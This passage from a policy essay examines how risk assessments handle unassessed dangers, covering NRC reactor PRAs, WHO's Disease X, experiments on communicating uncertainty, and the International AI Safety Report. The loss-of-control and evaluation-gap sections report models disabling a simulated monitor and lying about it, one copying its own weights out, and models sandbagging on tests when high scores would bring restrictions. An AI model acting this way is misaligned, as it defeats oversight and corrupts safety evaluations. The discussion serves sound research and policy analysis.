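The NRC still uses such calculations, now called probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). Its advisory committee on reactor safety asked for better treatment of uncertainty in 2003, and the result was the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), also known as NUREG-1855. It divides uncertainty due to lack of knowledge into three types, which analysts handle differently:

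| Type | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | How often does this pump fail? | Give a probability distribution |
| Model | Does this formula describe how operators behave under stress? | Try other plausible models and compare the results |
| Completeness | What is missing from the trees? | Bound known omissions, or limit the decision so that it does not depend on them |

The treatment in the last row works only for omissions that someone has noticed. If a plant's PRA does not cover fires, for example, the operator can estimate the most that fires could add to the risk, or promise not to change anything that affects fire protection. For omissions nobody has noticed, engineers rely on two older principles.

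A safety margin is the difference between the conditions designers expect and the conditions the equipment can survive. Suppose the worst accident in the model raises the pressure inside the reactor building to 4 bar, and the building can withstand 6. The building will still contain an accident that nobody thought of, whatever its cause, if the pressure stays below 6 bar.

The other principle is defence in depth, which means putting several independent barriers between the fuel and the public. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, a concrete building surrounds the vessel, and there are plans to evacuate people if all of these fail. If three barriers each fail independently one time in 100, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if a single event that occurs one time in 1,000 destroys all three, they will fail together about one time in 1,000. At Fukushima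 in 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. The barriers against losing power had seemed independent because nobody had allowed for such a high wave.

Defence in depth does not excuse failing to look for missing causes. The NRC also has a program of monitoring, feedback and corrective action to deal with incompleteness, so that an unexpected fault at one plant can lead to changes before it causes an accident.

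The rules also give omissions a practical consequence. An operator who wants to test a pump less often must show both that the calculated risk would hardly rise and that the change preserves safety margins and layers of defence. It is hard to find out how often this requirement has stopped a bad change, partly because operators are unlikely to request changes they expect the NRC to refuse.

The NRC handles sabotage in a similar way. It specifies an attacking force that every plant must be able to resist and tests the guards in mock assaults, without claiming to know how likely an attack is. So a regulator can act on a pathway without assigning it a probability, provided someone decides how strong an attack to prepare for. Critics can dispute that policy judgement, but they know that someone made it.

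The guidance has changed little recently. In August 2026 the NRC still listed the revision of March 2017 as the latest.

### Disease X and the families of viruses

The WHO went further than either EFSA or the NRC by naming a disease nobody had identified. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which began when no approved vaccine existed, the WHO drew up a list of diseases that urgently needed research. In February 2018 it added "Disease X" to the list, alongside Ebola, Lassa fever, Zika, and the coronavirus diseases MERS and SARS. The name stood for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill.

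Nobody can develop a vaccine against an unknown pathogen, but laboratories can prepare methods that work for many pathogens. A vaccine platform lets the manufacturer keep most of the product and the production process and change only the part that matches the new virus. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research, set out to prepare for Disease X with such platforms. By early 2019 it was funding them at Imperial College London, the University of Queensland and the company CureVac.

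This is fairly good evidence that the entry influenced spending. When Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, CEPI had Queensland and CureVac working on vaccines before the end of the month. But neither group's vaccine went into general use. Queensland's caused false positive HIV tests in some volunteers, and CureVac's first version protected too few people. Imperial's never reached a large trial.

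Several of the successful vaccines drew more on research into a named disease, MERS. Researchers studying it had found how to hold the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech used the same modification in their COVID-19 vaccines. Oxford University had already tested its platform with a MERS vaccine. People still disagree about whether COVID-19 was the first Disease X. The virus was new, as the definition required, but the list already named two of its close relatives.

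This experience is a reason to prepare for groups of related viruses. More than 200 scientists reviewed 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria, over 1,600 pathogens in all, for a framework that the WHO published in 2024. They judged how likely each family was to cause an international emergency and proposed prototypes, members chosen for in-depth study. Much of what researchers learn about a prototype should carry over if one of its relatives starts an epidemic. Britain's health security agency published a similar guide to 24 families in March 2025.

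A pathogen family is much easier to act on than Disease X, since a laboratory can order samples of a prototype and a funder can check whether anyone is working on it. The method assumes that members of a family behave alike, which is only partly true. Vaccines against one member may do little against another, and decades of research on HIV have produced no vaccine. The new framework also includes an unknown "Pathogen X", in case the next epidemic comes from a family that nobody ranked highly.

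The Disease X entry and its name have had drawbacks. When the World Economic Forum held a session on Disease X in January 2024, people claimed online that the Forum's members were planning a pandemic. More seriously, the entry was on a list for researchers and did not oblige any government to act. Two years after the WHO added it, hospitals around the world ran short of masks, which would have been useful against almost any new respiratory disease.

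## What experiments show about readers' response to stated gaps

EFSA and the NRC require assessors to report what they left out, assuming that readers will use the information well. Osman and colleagues have argued that the drive for openness about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good", and many scientists worry that they will lose the public's trust if they admit a gap. The opposite worry is that readers will take an unmentioned gap to mean zero risk. Psychologists have tested both concerns, though mostly with material about unemployment figures, sea levels and cars that won't start.

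### Ranges, caveats and trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how uncertain the number was, how much they trusted it and how much they trusted the people behind it.

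The researchers pooled the four online experiments and reported the results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Compared with the number alone | Range added | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| Number seems more uncertain | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
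| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If one reader is picked at random from each group, a *d* of −0.15 means that the reader who saw the range is the less trusting of the two about 54% of the time, barely above chance. For a reader who saw the sentence, the figure is about 65%.

Readers paid little attention to how far off a number could be, even when they were told, although it seems reasonable to trust a number less when that amount is unstated. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range didn't change how uncertain the number seemed, and neither did changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". Perhaps readers couldn't tell whether a range was wide for an unemployment figure. In the third experiment, putting "estimated" before the number didn't reduce trust, because readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

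Some readers of the BBC site saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They thought the figure slightly less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers had agreed to answer a survey and already trusted the statisticians. A later experiment with 10,519 people found much the same for COVID-19 statistics. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, report that a range may slightly lower trust in the number and has no effect on trust in its source.

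Older studies are less reassuring. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes work on environmental health risks in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Two groups of readers can therefore react in opposite ways even when the average effect is near zero.

### A cause that nobody can quantify

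All the texts in the Cambridge experiments concerned quantities that somebody had measured or counted, but an unassessed pathway has no central estimate to put a range around. Lauren Howe and her colleagues ran the closest experiment on trust, with a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults.

Participants read that the sea would rise by about 4 feet over the next century. Some also read a worst case of 7 feet, and others read both that and a best case of 1 foot. Half of all participants then read that storm surge "could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways". According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility* (2019), the full range raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points over the single estimate. With the storm surge statement, the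 share was 4.9 points lower than with the single estimate alone.

Neither figure is precise. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups of that size can be as large as 10 points. Stanford News gives no margin of error for either result.

The storm surge statement also combined a named cause, a warning that it would make matters worse, and an admission that nobody could predict by how much. Howe adds in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that participants read about hurricanes becoming more intense and driving seawater further inland. The experiment can't show which of these elements lowered trust. A fairer test of disclosure would have given another group the same news about hurricanes with a number for how much worse matters would get.

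Howe suggests that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming the public with factors that nobody can quantify. This is sensible advice if the aim is to be believed, but an assessment panel that followed it would leave out the pathways it understands least, as the 1975 nuclear war study left out smoke. A forecast that omits storm surge is a poor guide to flood damage, so readers are right to trust it less for that purpose. Van der Bles and colleagues similarly call their own results "not entirely inappropriate".

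Giving a range raised trust in Howe's experiments and lowered it very slightly in the Cambridge ones. One plausible explanation, which neither group of researchers tested, is that people expect a forecast to be uncertain but think of unemployment as something officials simply count.

### What readers do with missing causes

The most direct evidence on omission comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which used the kind of diagram on which the Reactor Safety Study relied. The diagram sorted the reasons why a car might fail to start into six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief), with a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

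Two groups of students saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved those failures to "all other problems". Later the same researchers gave the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), along with those for professional mechanics. The middle column here shows what people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches and "other" together:

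| Readers and missing branches | Should have gone to "other" | Went to "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Students; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 47% | 14% |
| Students; no battery, fuel or engine | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 44% | 22% |

When a tree of reasons a car might fail to start had branches removed, people assigned most of the missing failures to the branches that remained. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. Leaving causes out therefore made the total risk look smaller, although nobody assumed the missing causes contributed nothing.

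Right before the task, the instructions had warned everyone that the branches "probably don't cover all possibilities". This was a general caveat, like the one in the covering letter to the 1975 nuclear war study, and it didn't come close to correcting the error. Slovic and his colleagues do not report what would have happened if the warning had named the ignition system.

People can also feel well informed when they are not. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. One group read three arguments for merging and three against, while the others read only one side. Those who read one side thought their information just as adequate as the first group did, and they were more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale, *d* = 0.30).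 Of those who read both sides, 55% recommended merging. The share was about 33 percentage points higher among those who read only the arguments for it.

Some of the readers who had seen only one side then got the missing arguments. Most kept their first recommendation: 64% of those who had started with the case for merging and 68% of those who had started with the case against. The experiment didn't test the effect of telling readers that arguments were missing, which is closer to what a list of unassessed pathways does.

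In economic theory, readers should assume the worst about anything a seller doesn't disclose, so sellers with even mediocre news should prefer to publish it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it. Players withheld bad news, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A scientific panel usually has less to gain from silence than a seller does, but governments reading about rare disasters get almost no feedback, so they have little chance to learn what a panel's silence meant.

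### Defined words and where to put the definition

The IPCC's experience with its likelihood terms suggests that a fixed term such as "not assessed", explained in a glossary, may not solve the problem. David Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each one meant. In all 25 samples the answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so participants took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended and "very unlikely" a higher one.

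One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. The other saw the numbers inside each sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news report on the study, 27% of people interpreted the phrases as the IPCC meant them, and 40% did so when they got the numbers. Adding a few characters clearly helped, but most readers still misinterpreted the phrases. Budescu also favors moving the boundaries of the terms to match ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues rescored existing answers from Britain and Australia against such boundaries, about 40% were consistent, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions.

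Together with the fault-tree experiments, this result suggests that readers overestimate a danger that a panel calls "very unlikely" and underestimate one that it leaves out. A report that dismisses one pathway and omits another could therefore leave readers more worried about the first, even if the second is worse.

The studies differ on whether people's politics affect how they respond to stated uncertainty. A researcher on the IPCC survey said that readers' opinions influenced their interpretations. But when van der Bles and colleagues used migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less overall and reacted to the stated uncertainty as everyone else did. A vague word probably leaves more room for wishful reading than a range does.

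Where a range exists, the results support giving it with the central estimate, in the same sentence as the claim. Words like "estimated" are useless as a warning. There is much less evidence on what to write when there is no number. A general caveat has little effect, and naming a cause without indicating its size may reduce trust somewhat. Giving a bound, or at least saying which way the omission would move the result, should help, but this is an extrapolation from the evidence about ranges.

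### Officials and experts as readers

Almost all of these participants were members of the public or students. The mechanics were the main exception, and Slovic and his colleagues thought them nearly as insensitive to omissions as the students. But with the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing failures to "other", compared with about a sixth for the students. There were only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by omissions, though they still didn't adjust fully.

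A mechanic can notice that the ignition is missing because he has repaired many of them. Officials reading about AI have no such experience, and for some pathways neither does anyone else. They are probably more like the students, or worse off, since the students at least had cars. The British officials who misread "low likelihood" show that real officials can misread reports too, but that finding did not come from an experiment comparing two versions of a report.

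Governments differ from survey participants in other ways too. They have advisers who can call the authors, and they often read a summary that someone else wrote. They may also want a reason to act or to do nothing, whereas a survey participant who reads about unemployment for two minutes has no such interest.

A list could also make readers worry too much. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine and therefore seem more probable, whatever the evidence. In their example, scientists in the 1970s raised the remote possibility that genetically engineered organisms could escape. They won praise at first, but frightening scenarios then filled the public debate, and the scientists soon regretted having spoken. This is an anecdote, and the scientists were hardly neutral about it, but the same could happen to an AI panel that describes a pathway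 vividly.

### A test of a list of unassessed pathways

No published experiment seems to have compared readers' responses to a risk report with and without a list of unassessed pathways. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) comes close in design, though it concerns health advice from chatbots. Participants saw cards that named individual risks, in some versions after cards explaining what causes them. The researchers measured participants' trust and their confidence in judging when to rely on a chatbot. The second measure is closer to what an official needs.

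A test for assessments could use an invented technology, such as a new type of power plant, so that nobody starts with an opinion. Each participant would read one of five versions of the same report:

1. Six pathways to a serious accident, each with a probability.
2. Three of the pathways, with no mention of the others.
3. The same three, with a sentence saying that other causes may exist.
4. The same three, with a list that names the missing ones, why nobody assessed them and what would allow an assessment.
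5. The same list, with an upper bound for each missing pathway.

Readers would give the lowest and highest chance of an accident that they consider plausible, rate their trust in the numbers and the authors, and divide a budget between known dangers, research and general protection such as evacuation plans. Version 1 would be the benchmark, as the full tree was in the car experiment. If the list in version 4 works, its readers should give a higher upper figure than readers of versions 2 and 3 and move some money to research. To test whether the list causes needless alarm, the experiment would show half the readers of version 4 three far-fetched pathways instead of the real ones. If their estimates rose as much as the other half's, the list would be frightening people without informing them.

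For the usual 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a *d* of 0.2), the experiment would need about 400 people per version, or 2,000 in all, which is feasible with the public but not with senior officials. About 320 officials would be enough to detect a medium effect (0.5). A week later, the researchers could tell participants that an accident had happened through one of the missing pathways, and ask again how far they trusted the authors. None of the experiments above measured trust in a report's authors after readers learned what the report had left out.

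## What the International AI Safety Report says it cannot evaluate

The International AI Safety Report gives officials an assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many different kinds of task. Governments commissioned it in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. The report names many of its own gaps and explains at length why it cannot evaluate some dangers, but it rarely states how likely a danger is.

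### Authors, reviewers and editions

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of May 2024, described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". Seventy-five experts contributed to it. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) introduced a shorter "key update" in October 2025, arguing that a year between editions was too long, though the IPCC takes five to seven. According to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the update warned that models can notice a test and change their answers, so it is doubtful that developers can assess them accurately before release. A second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), followed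 in November and covered safeguards and risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled that year, but nobody could be sure how well the frameworks worked.

Governments have much less control over the report's text than over the IPCC's. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. The writers decide what goes in, and Bengio has final responsibility. Governments therefore cannot remove sentences, but they have not endorsed the text either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the report discusses, were among the companies that commented on the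 2026 draft.

### The evidence dilemma

In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) frame the problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may get stuck with useless or harmful measures, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, the harm from AI may come first. Weitzman made a similar point about extreme climate damage, and the UN's scientific panel on AI named the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

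The dilemma is most serious for measures that are expensive or hard to undo. Opening windows against COVID-19 would have done little harm even if it had proved unnecessary. Likewise, a rule that companies must report accidents is far less burdensome than a ban on a type of model, so it needs less evidence. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and leave governments to compare the two possible errors. This fits their mandate, but it lets both sides of almost any argument about AI policy quote the dilemma.

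### What the 2026 edition judges about three dangers

The authors warn that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. Each section on a risk also has a passage headed "Evidence gaps". For the three dangers that matter most here, their position in early 2026 was as follows:

| Danger | What the authors judge | What they call uncertain | Main evidence gap | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
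| Biological and chemical weapons | AI matches or beats experts on many tests of relevant knowledge | How far this raises the real risk, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and skill | Few studies of what people can actually do with AI's help | None given |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI | Whether AI has made attacks worse overall, and whether it helps attackers or defenders more | Reports of incidents rarely show what AI contributed | In words, and only for past trends |
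| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but show early signs of them | Likelihood, nature and timing | No detailed threat modelling and no agreed danger thresholds | None given |

The biological evidence comes largely from tests of knowledge. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at finding faults in virology procedures. To see whether such knowledge helps people, researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and used weaker models. In a newer study of its own model, Anthropic found that the model helped substantially with tasks that stand in for steps in acquiring a weapon.

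Researchers use harmless stand-ins because a realistic study could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and its results could help an attacker. Better methods alone will therefore not close this gap. The International AI Safety Report also says it is unclear whether existing tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. In 2007 the IPCC could at least have told readers in which direction its omission probably pushed the result. Biological and chemical weapons come close to being an unassessed pathway despite getting seven pages, because the report states neither how likely an attack is nor how much AI adds to the danger.

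The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because attacks are happening. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. One developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in a break-in. The International AI Safety Report found no reported attack that AI had carried out entirely by itself, but it covered only evidence published before December 2025. That finding may no longer hold, since OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

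The cyberattack section is the only one of the three that uses likelihood terms for a harm. The International AI Safety Report calls AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. The table where these terms appear gives no percentages for them, so a reader who knows the IPCC's scale can't tell whether "very likely" means at least 90% here too. Oddly, the firmest judgement is about phishing, which the report places outside the section's scope.

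The International AI Safety Report is most explicit about what is not known when it discusses loss of control. It defines this as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this would require systems that have the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them enough access to do harm. Laboratory experiments have produced partial examples of the first two. Some models that were told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. One copied what it had been told were its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server.

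The International AI Safety Report says without qualification in its summary that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". It soon warns that models increasingly recognise tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. These two statements are hard to reconcile if the first rests only on tests. The best support for the first is that users could see AI agents fail at the time. Agents lost track of long tasks, and a pop-up advertisement could derail one completely. A system that was hiding its abilities would have had to fail its paying customers as well, which seems far-fetched. But the report also says that the length of software task agents could complete was doubling about every seven months, so a judgement that depends on this weakness will not stay valid for long.

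### Why a test can miss a dangerous capability

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be afterwards. The gap can make AI look better than it is, partly because some models have seen the test questions during training. In one study, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%.

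In tests for dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is more worrying than overestimating it. One cause of underestimation is that testers may not draw out a model's best performance, which depends on how they phrase the task, what tools they provide and how much computing power the model may use while working on an answer. Outsiders have reportedly built extra software around some models and got better hacking results than pre-release tests had shown. A low score therefore shows that a model failed under the conditions tested, but someone with more patience or a larger budget may get better results.

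Another cause is that a model may behave differently when a test is recognisable as a test. In some experiments, models scored lower on ability tests when they were told that a high score would lead to restrictions. The written reasoning that some models produce before answering has also mentioned that a task might be a test. This behaviour only requires the model's output to depend on cues that are present in tests and absent in ordinary use. The model does not have to be conscious or have plans in the human sense. Training against the behaviour reduces it but does not remove it, and can instead teach the model to produce output that gets past the monitoring. The earlier cases did not prepare assessors for this problem, because chlorine reacts the same way whether or not it is being measured.

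Testers also can't foresee everything people will do with a system. In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models then made errors, such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

The International AI Safety Report lacks some evidence that companies and governments already have. Companies know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model performed on internal tests, but they keep much of this secret. They also have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell. Governments classify some of what they know about weapons. When a climate panel lacks observations, usually nobody has them. An AI panel has to say whether evidence does not exist or is secret, because a government can address a company's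 secrecy much sooner than a gap in science.

### What "could not rule out" means

The best-known statement in the 2026 edition is about biological weapons. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), published by the Office of the Chair, says that several companies added safeguards after testing "could not rule out the possibility" that their models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

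This does not show that the models help. Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it raises novices' success rate on a stand-in task by at least 10 percentage points. In its trial, 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 8 of 50 succeed with it. That is a 6-point improvement, but with groups this small, the margin of error runs from about 7 points worse to 19 points better. The trial neither shows that the model helps at all nor rules out that it helps by far more than 10 points.

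Now suppose the company repeats the trial with 1,000 people in each group and gets the same success rates. The range of plausible effects narrows to about 3 to 9 percentage points. The company has found that the model helps novices and has ruled out help of 10 points or more, at least on that task. So a company can be unable to rule out a danger even when it has no good evidence for it, and it can find a small danger while ruling out a serious one.

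Whether a company "could not rule out" a danger therefore depends on the quality of its test as much as on the model. A company that tested nothing could truthfully use the same words. The phrase is informative only if the company had specified a level of help that would worry it and run a test that would probably have shown the model to be below that level if it was. Readers also need to know how close the test came to excluding the danger, because a narrow failure should worry them differently from a test that was too small to exclude anything.

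The phrase also covers three different situations, as the authors' own summary of the companies' statements shows:

- OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence".
- Anthropic found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached its danger threshold, but could not rule out that further tests would find some.
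- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

The first two are decisions made under uncertainty, in which the company placed the burden of proof on showing safety, as EU law did for the food colouring titanium dioxide. That was reasonable for a harm this severe. The third is a positive test result, but for an early warning sign rather than the danger itself. But a minister who hears "could not rule out" from three companies may think that three tests indicated the same danger.

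Journalists can also misreport what the doubt is about. The report says it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who want such weapons. BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* mentioned the developers' safeguards and then said that, according to the report, it is hard to tell how far "this" would constrain bad actors. Most readers will take "this" to mean the safeguards. The report also expresses doubts about safeguards, but a government that wants stronger material barriers would control equipment sales or DNA synthesis rather than regulate chatbots.

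### What the authors left out on purpose

The 2026 edition narrows its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Bengio explains in the foreword that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the narrower scope avoids overlap with other work, including the UN panel's.

According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also covered "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright", which the 2026 edition omits. This helps, since a reader who cares about privacy knows to look elsewhere, but the footnote is incomplete. The 2025 edition also listed as risks the unequal distribution of AI research between countries and the concentration of the market in a few companies. Neither has its own section in 2026, although the new edition does discuss the danger of many services depending on a few models. In another foreword,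 India's technology minister still lists concentration of power among the subjects the 2026 edition reviews.

Bengio seems to regret the lack of attention to this subject. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview Transformer published when the 2026 edition came out, he said people overlook how AI could create monopolies or help politicians hold on to power.

The footnote also lists only subjects that an earlier edition had covered. Military uses of AI have no section in the 2026 edition, and the statement of scope does not mention them. The International AI Safety Report does say that its chapter on risks is "not an exhaustive survey", but a general caveat of this kind hardly helped the students with the incomplete car diagram.

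### Scenarios without probabilities, and forecasts with them

The International AI Safety Report uses four scenarios that the OECD developed for 2030 to show how uncertain the future of AI is. In the first, progress stalls and AI still needs a lot of human help. In the second, progress slows and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace and AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates and AI matches or surpasses people at intellectual work in general. The report explains how each scenario could come about and gives a historical parallel. The parallel for the first is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

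The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities, so they are storylines like those the IPCC uses for ice sheets. They would help governments more if the International AI Safety Report had connected them to the dangers it describes. Its section on loss of control says that current agents cannot work alone for long enough to cause it. The third scenario describes agents that can, but the report does not say how this would change the risk.

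The International AI Safety Report uses numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record. In a pilot study, the institute asked how likely it was that AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median specialist said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The superforecasters' median apparently rose to 18% for a future in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects. A single combined number would have hidden the gap between the two groups, which is useful to know about.

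The institute's experts also expect AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. So the 2026 edition gives a forecast of electricity use to one decimal place, but no estimate from anyone of the chance of a biological attack or of losing control of AI. There is a good reason for this, since electricity use has a long record and everyone can check the result in a few years, while neither is true of the other two. But the edition could have reported the spread of experts' estimates of the rarer dangers, as it did for the speed of progress.

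### Loss of control in 2024 and 2026

In the summary of the interim edition, Bengio and his co-authors listed society losing control over AI among the risks that "could emerge", along with large effects on jobs and AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks. They wrote that researchers debated how likely these scenarios were. By 2026 they had evidence of real AI-assisted hacking, but loss of control was still hypothetical. They described what AI systems could and couldn't do at the time, and listed the abilities a system would need for loss of control to happen.

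The 2026 edition also explains expert disagreement differently. The 2024 report attributed it to different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what steps society would take and how well those steps would work. The 2026 edition again mentions future abilities, but adds how AI systems will tend to behave and where people will use them. This is some progress, because researchers can run experiments on a model's behaviour but can only guess at the steps society will take. The wording on likelihood has hardly changed. The 2024 report said that researchers debated it, and the 2026 edition says that expert opinion "varies greatly". Neither phrase shows whether the worried experts are a small minority or half the field.

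### The critics' case

The 2026 edition can be criticised for giving speculative risks too much room. It dropped bias and privacy risks, which are already causing documented harm, but kept loss of control, which has never happened. Loss of control gets the most pages of any risk, about eight, compared with five for AI-generated scams and sexual images. The edition does report that some experts consider catastrophic outcomes implausible, because they think either that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Sceptics also took part, including Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor as a member of the writing group. The two have argued elsewhere that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to unfold.

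Bengio answered, in the interview with Transformer, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that evidence for them, such as early signs of deception, was now appearing. He is right that the behaviour is real, but most of the evidence comes from laboratories, often from experiments designed to provoke it, and his co-authors write that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether such behaviour would grow into a loss of control. The better defence is that many other bodies study privacy and bias, so an assessment that concentrates on poorly understood dangers should devote its pages to them, provided that readers don't mistake the number of pages for a measure of the risk.

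Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology criticised the 2025 edition on different grounds a week after it came out. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazards in a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. In this tradition, a model cannot be safe or unsafe by itself. For example, a chatbot that gives the same correct advice every time is reliable, but it could still endanger patients in a clinic where nobody has time to check whether the advice fits the case. Dobbe thought the report had recognised the value of this approach in its chapter on managing risks, but left it out of the summary and concentrated on technical fixes.

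The 2026 edition partly addresses Dobbe's concerns. It treats the setting in which people use an AI system as one of three conditions for loss of control, and it includes a section on making society more resilient. It also credits Dobbe as an informal reviewer.

His other complaint, which still applies, was that the 2025 edition treated its risks "without broader reflection on how complete these lists are" and did not explain how they had been chosen. System safety would not have guaranteed a complete list, since its analysts can also overlook a hazard, as Rasmussen's team did with their diagrams of reactor accidents, but it would have required them to record how they searched. The 2026 edition describes who reviewed its drafts and mentions "extensive consultation" about the narrower scope, but it does not list the risks that reviewers proposed and the report left out.

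## The UN scientific panel on AI and its 2026 brief on loss of control

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. In July 2026 the panel published a list of subjects on which scientists cannot yet draw confident conclusions, but did not include loss of control. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. The panel responded in September with a brief on loss of control, in which it handled the uncertainty more carefully than it had in July.

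### How the panel works

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution 79/325 in August 2025. It confirmed the panel's 40 members, who come from all regions, in February 2026 (AFP, *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI*, 2026). They first met on 3 March and published a report on 1 July, four months later, which is far less time than an IPCC cycle takes.

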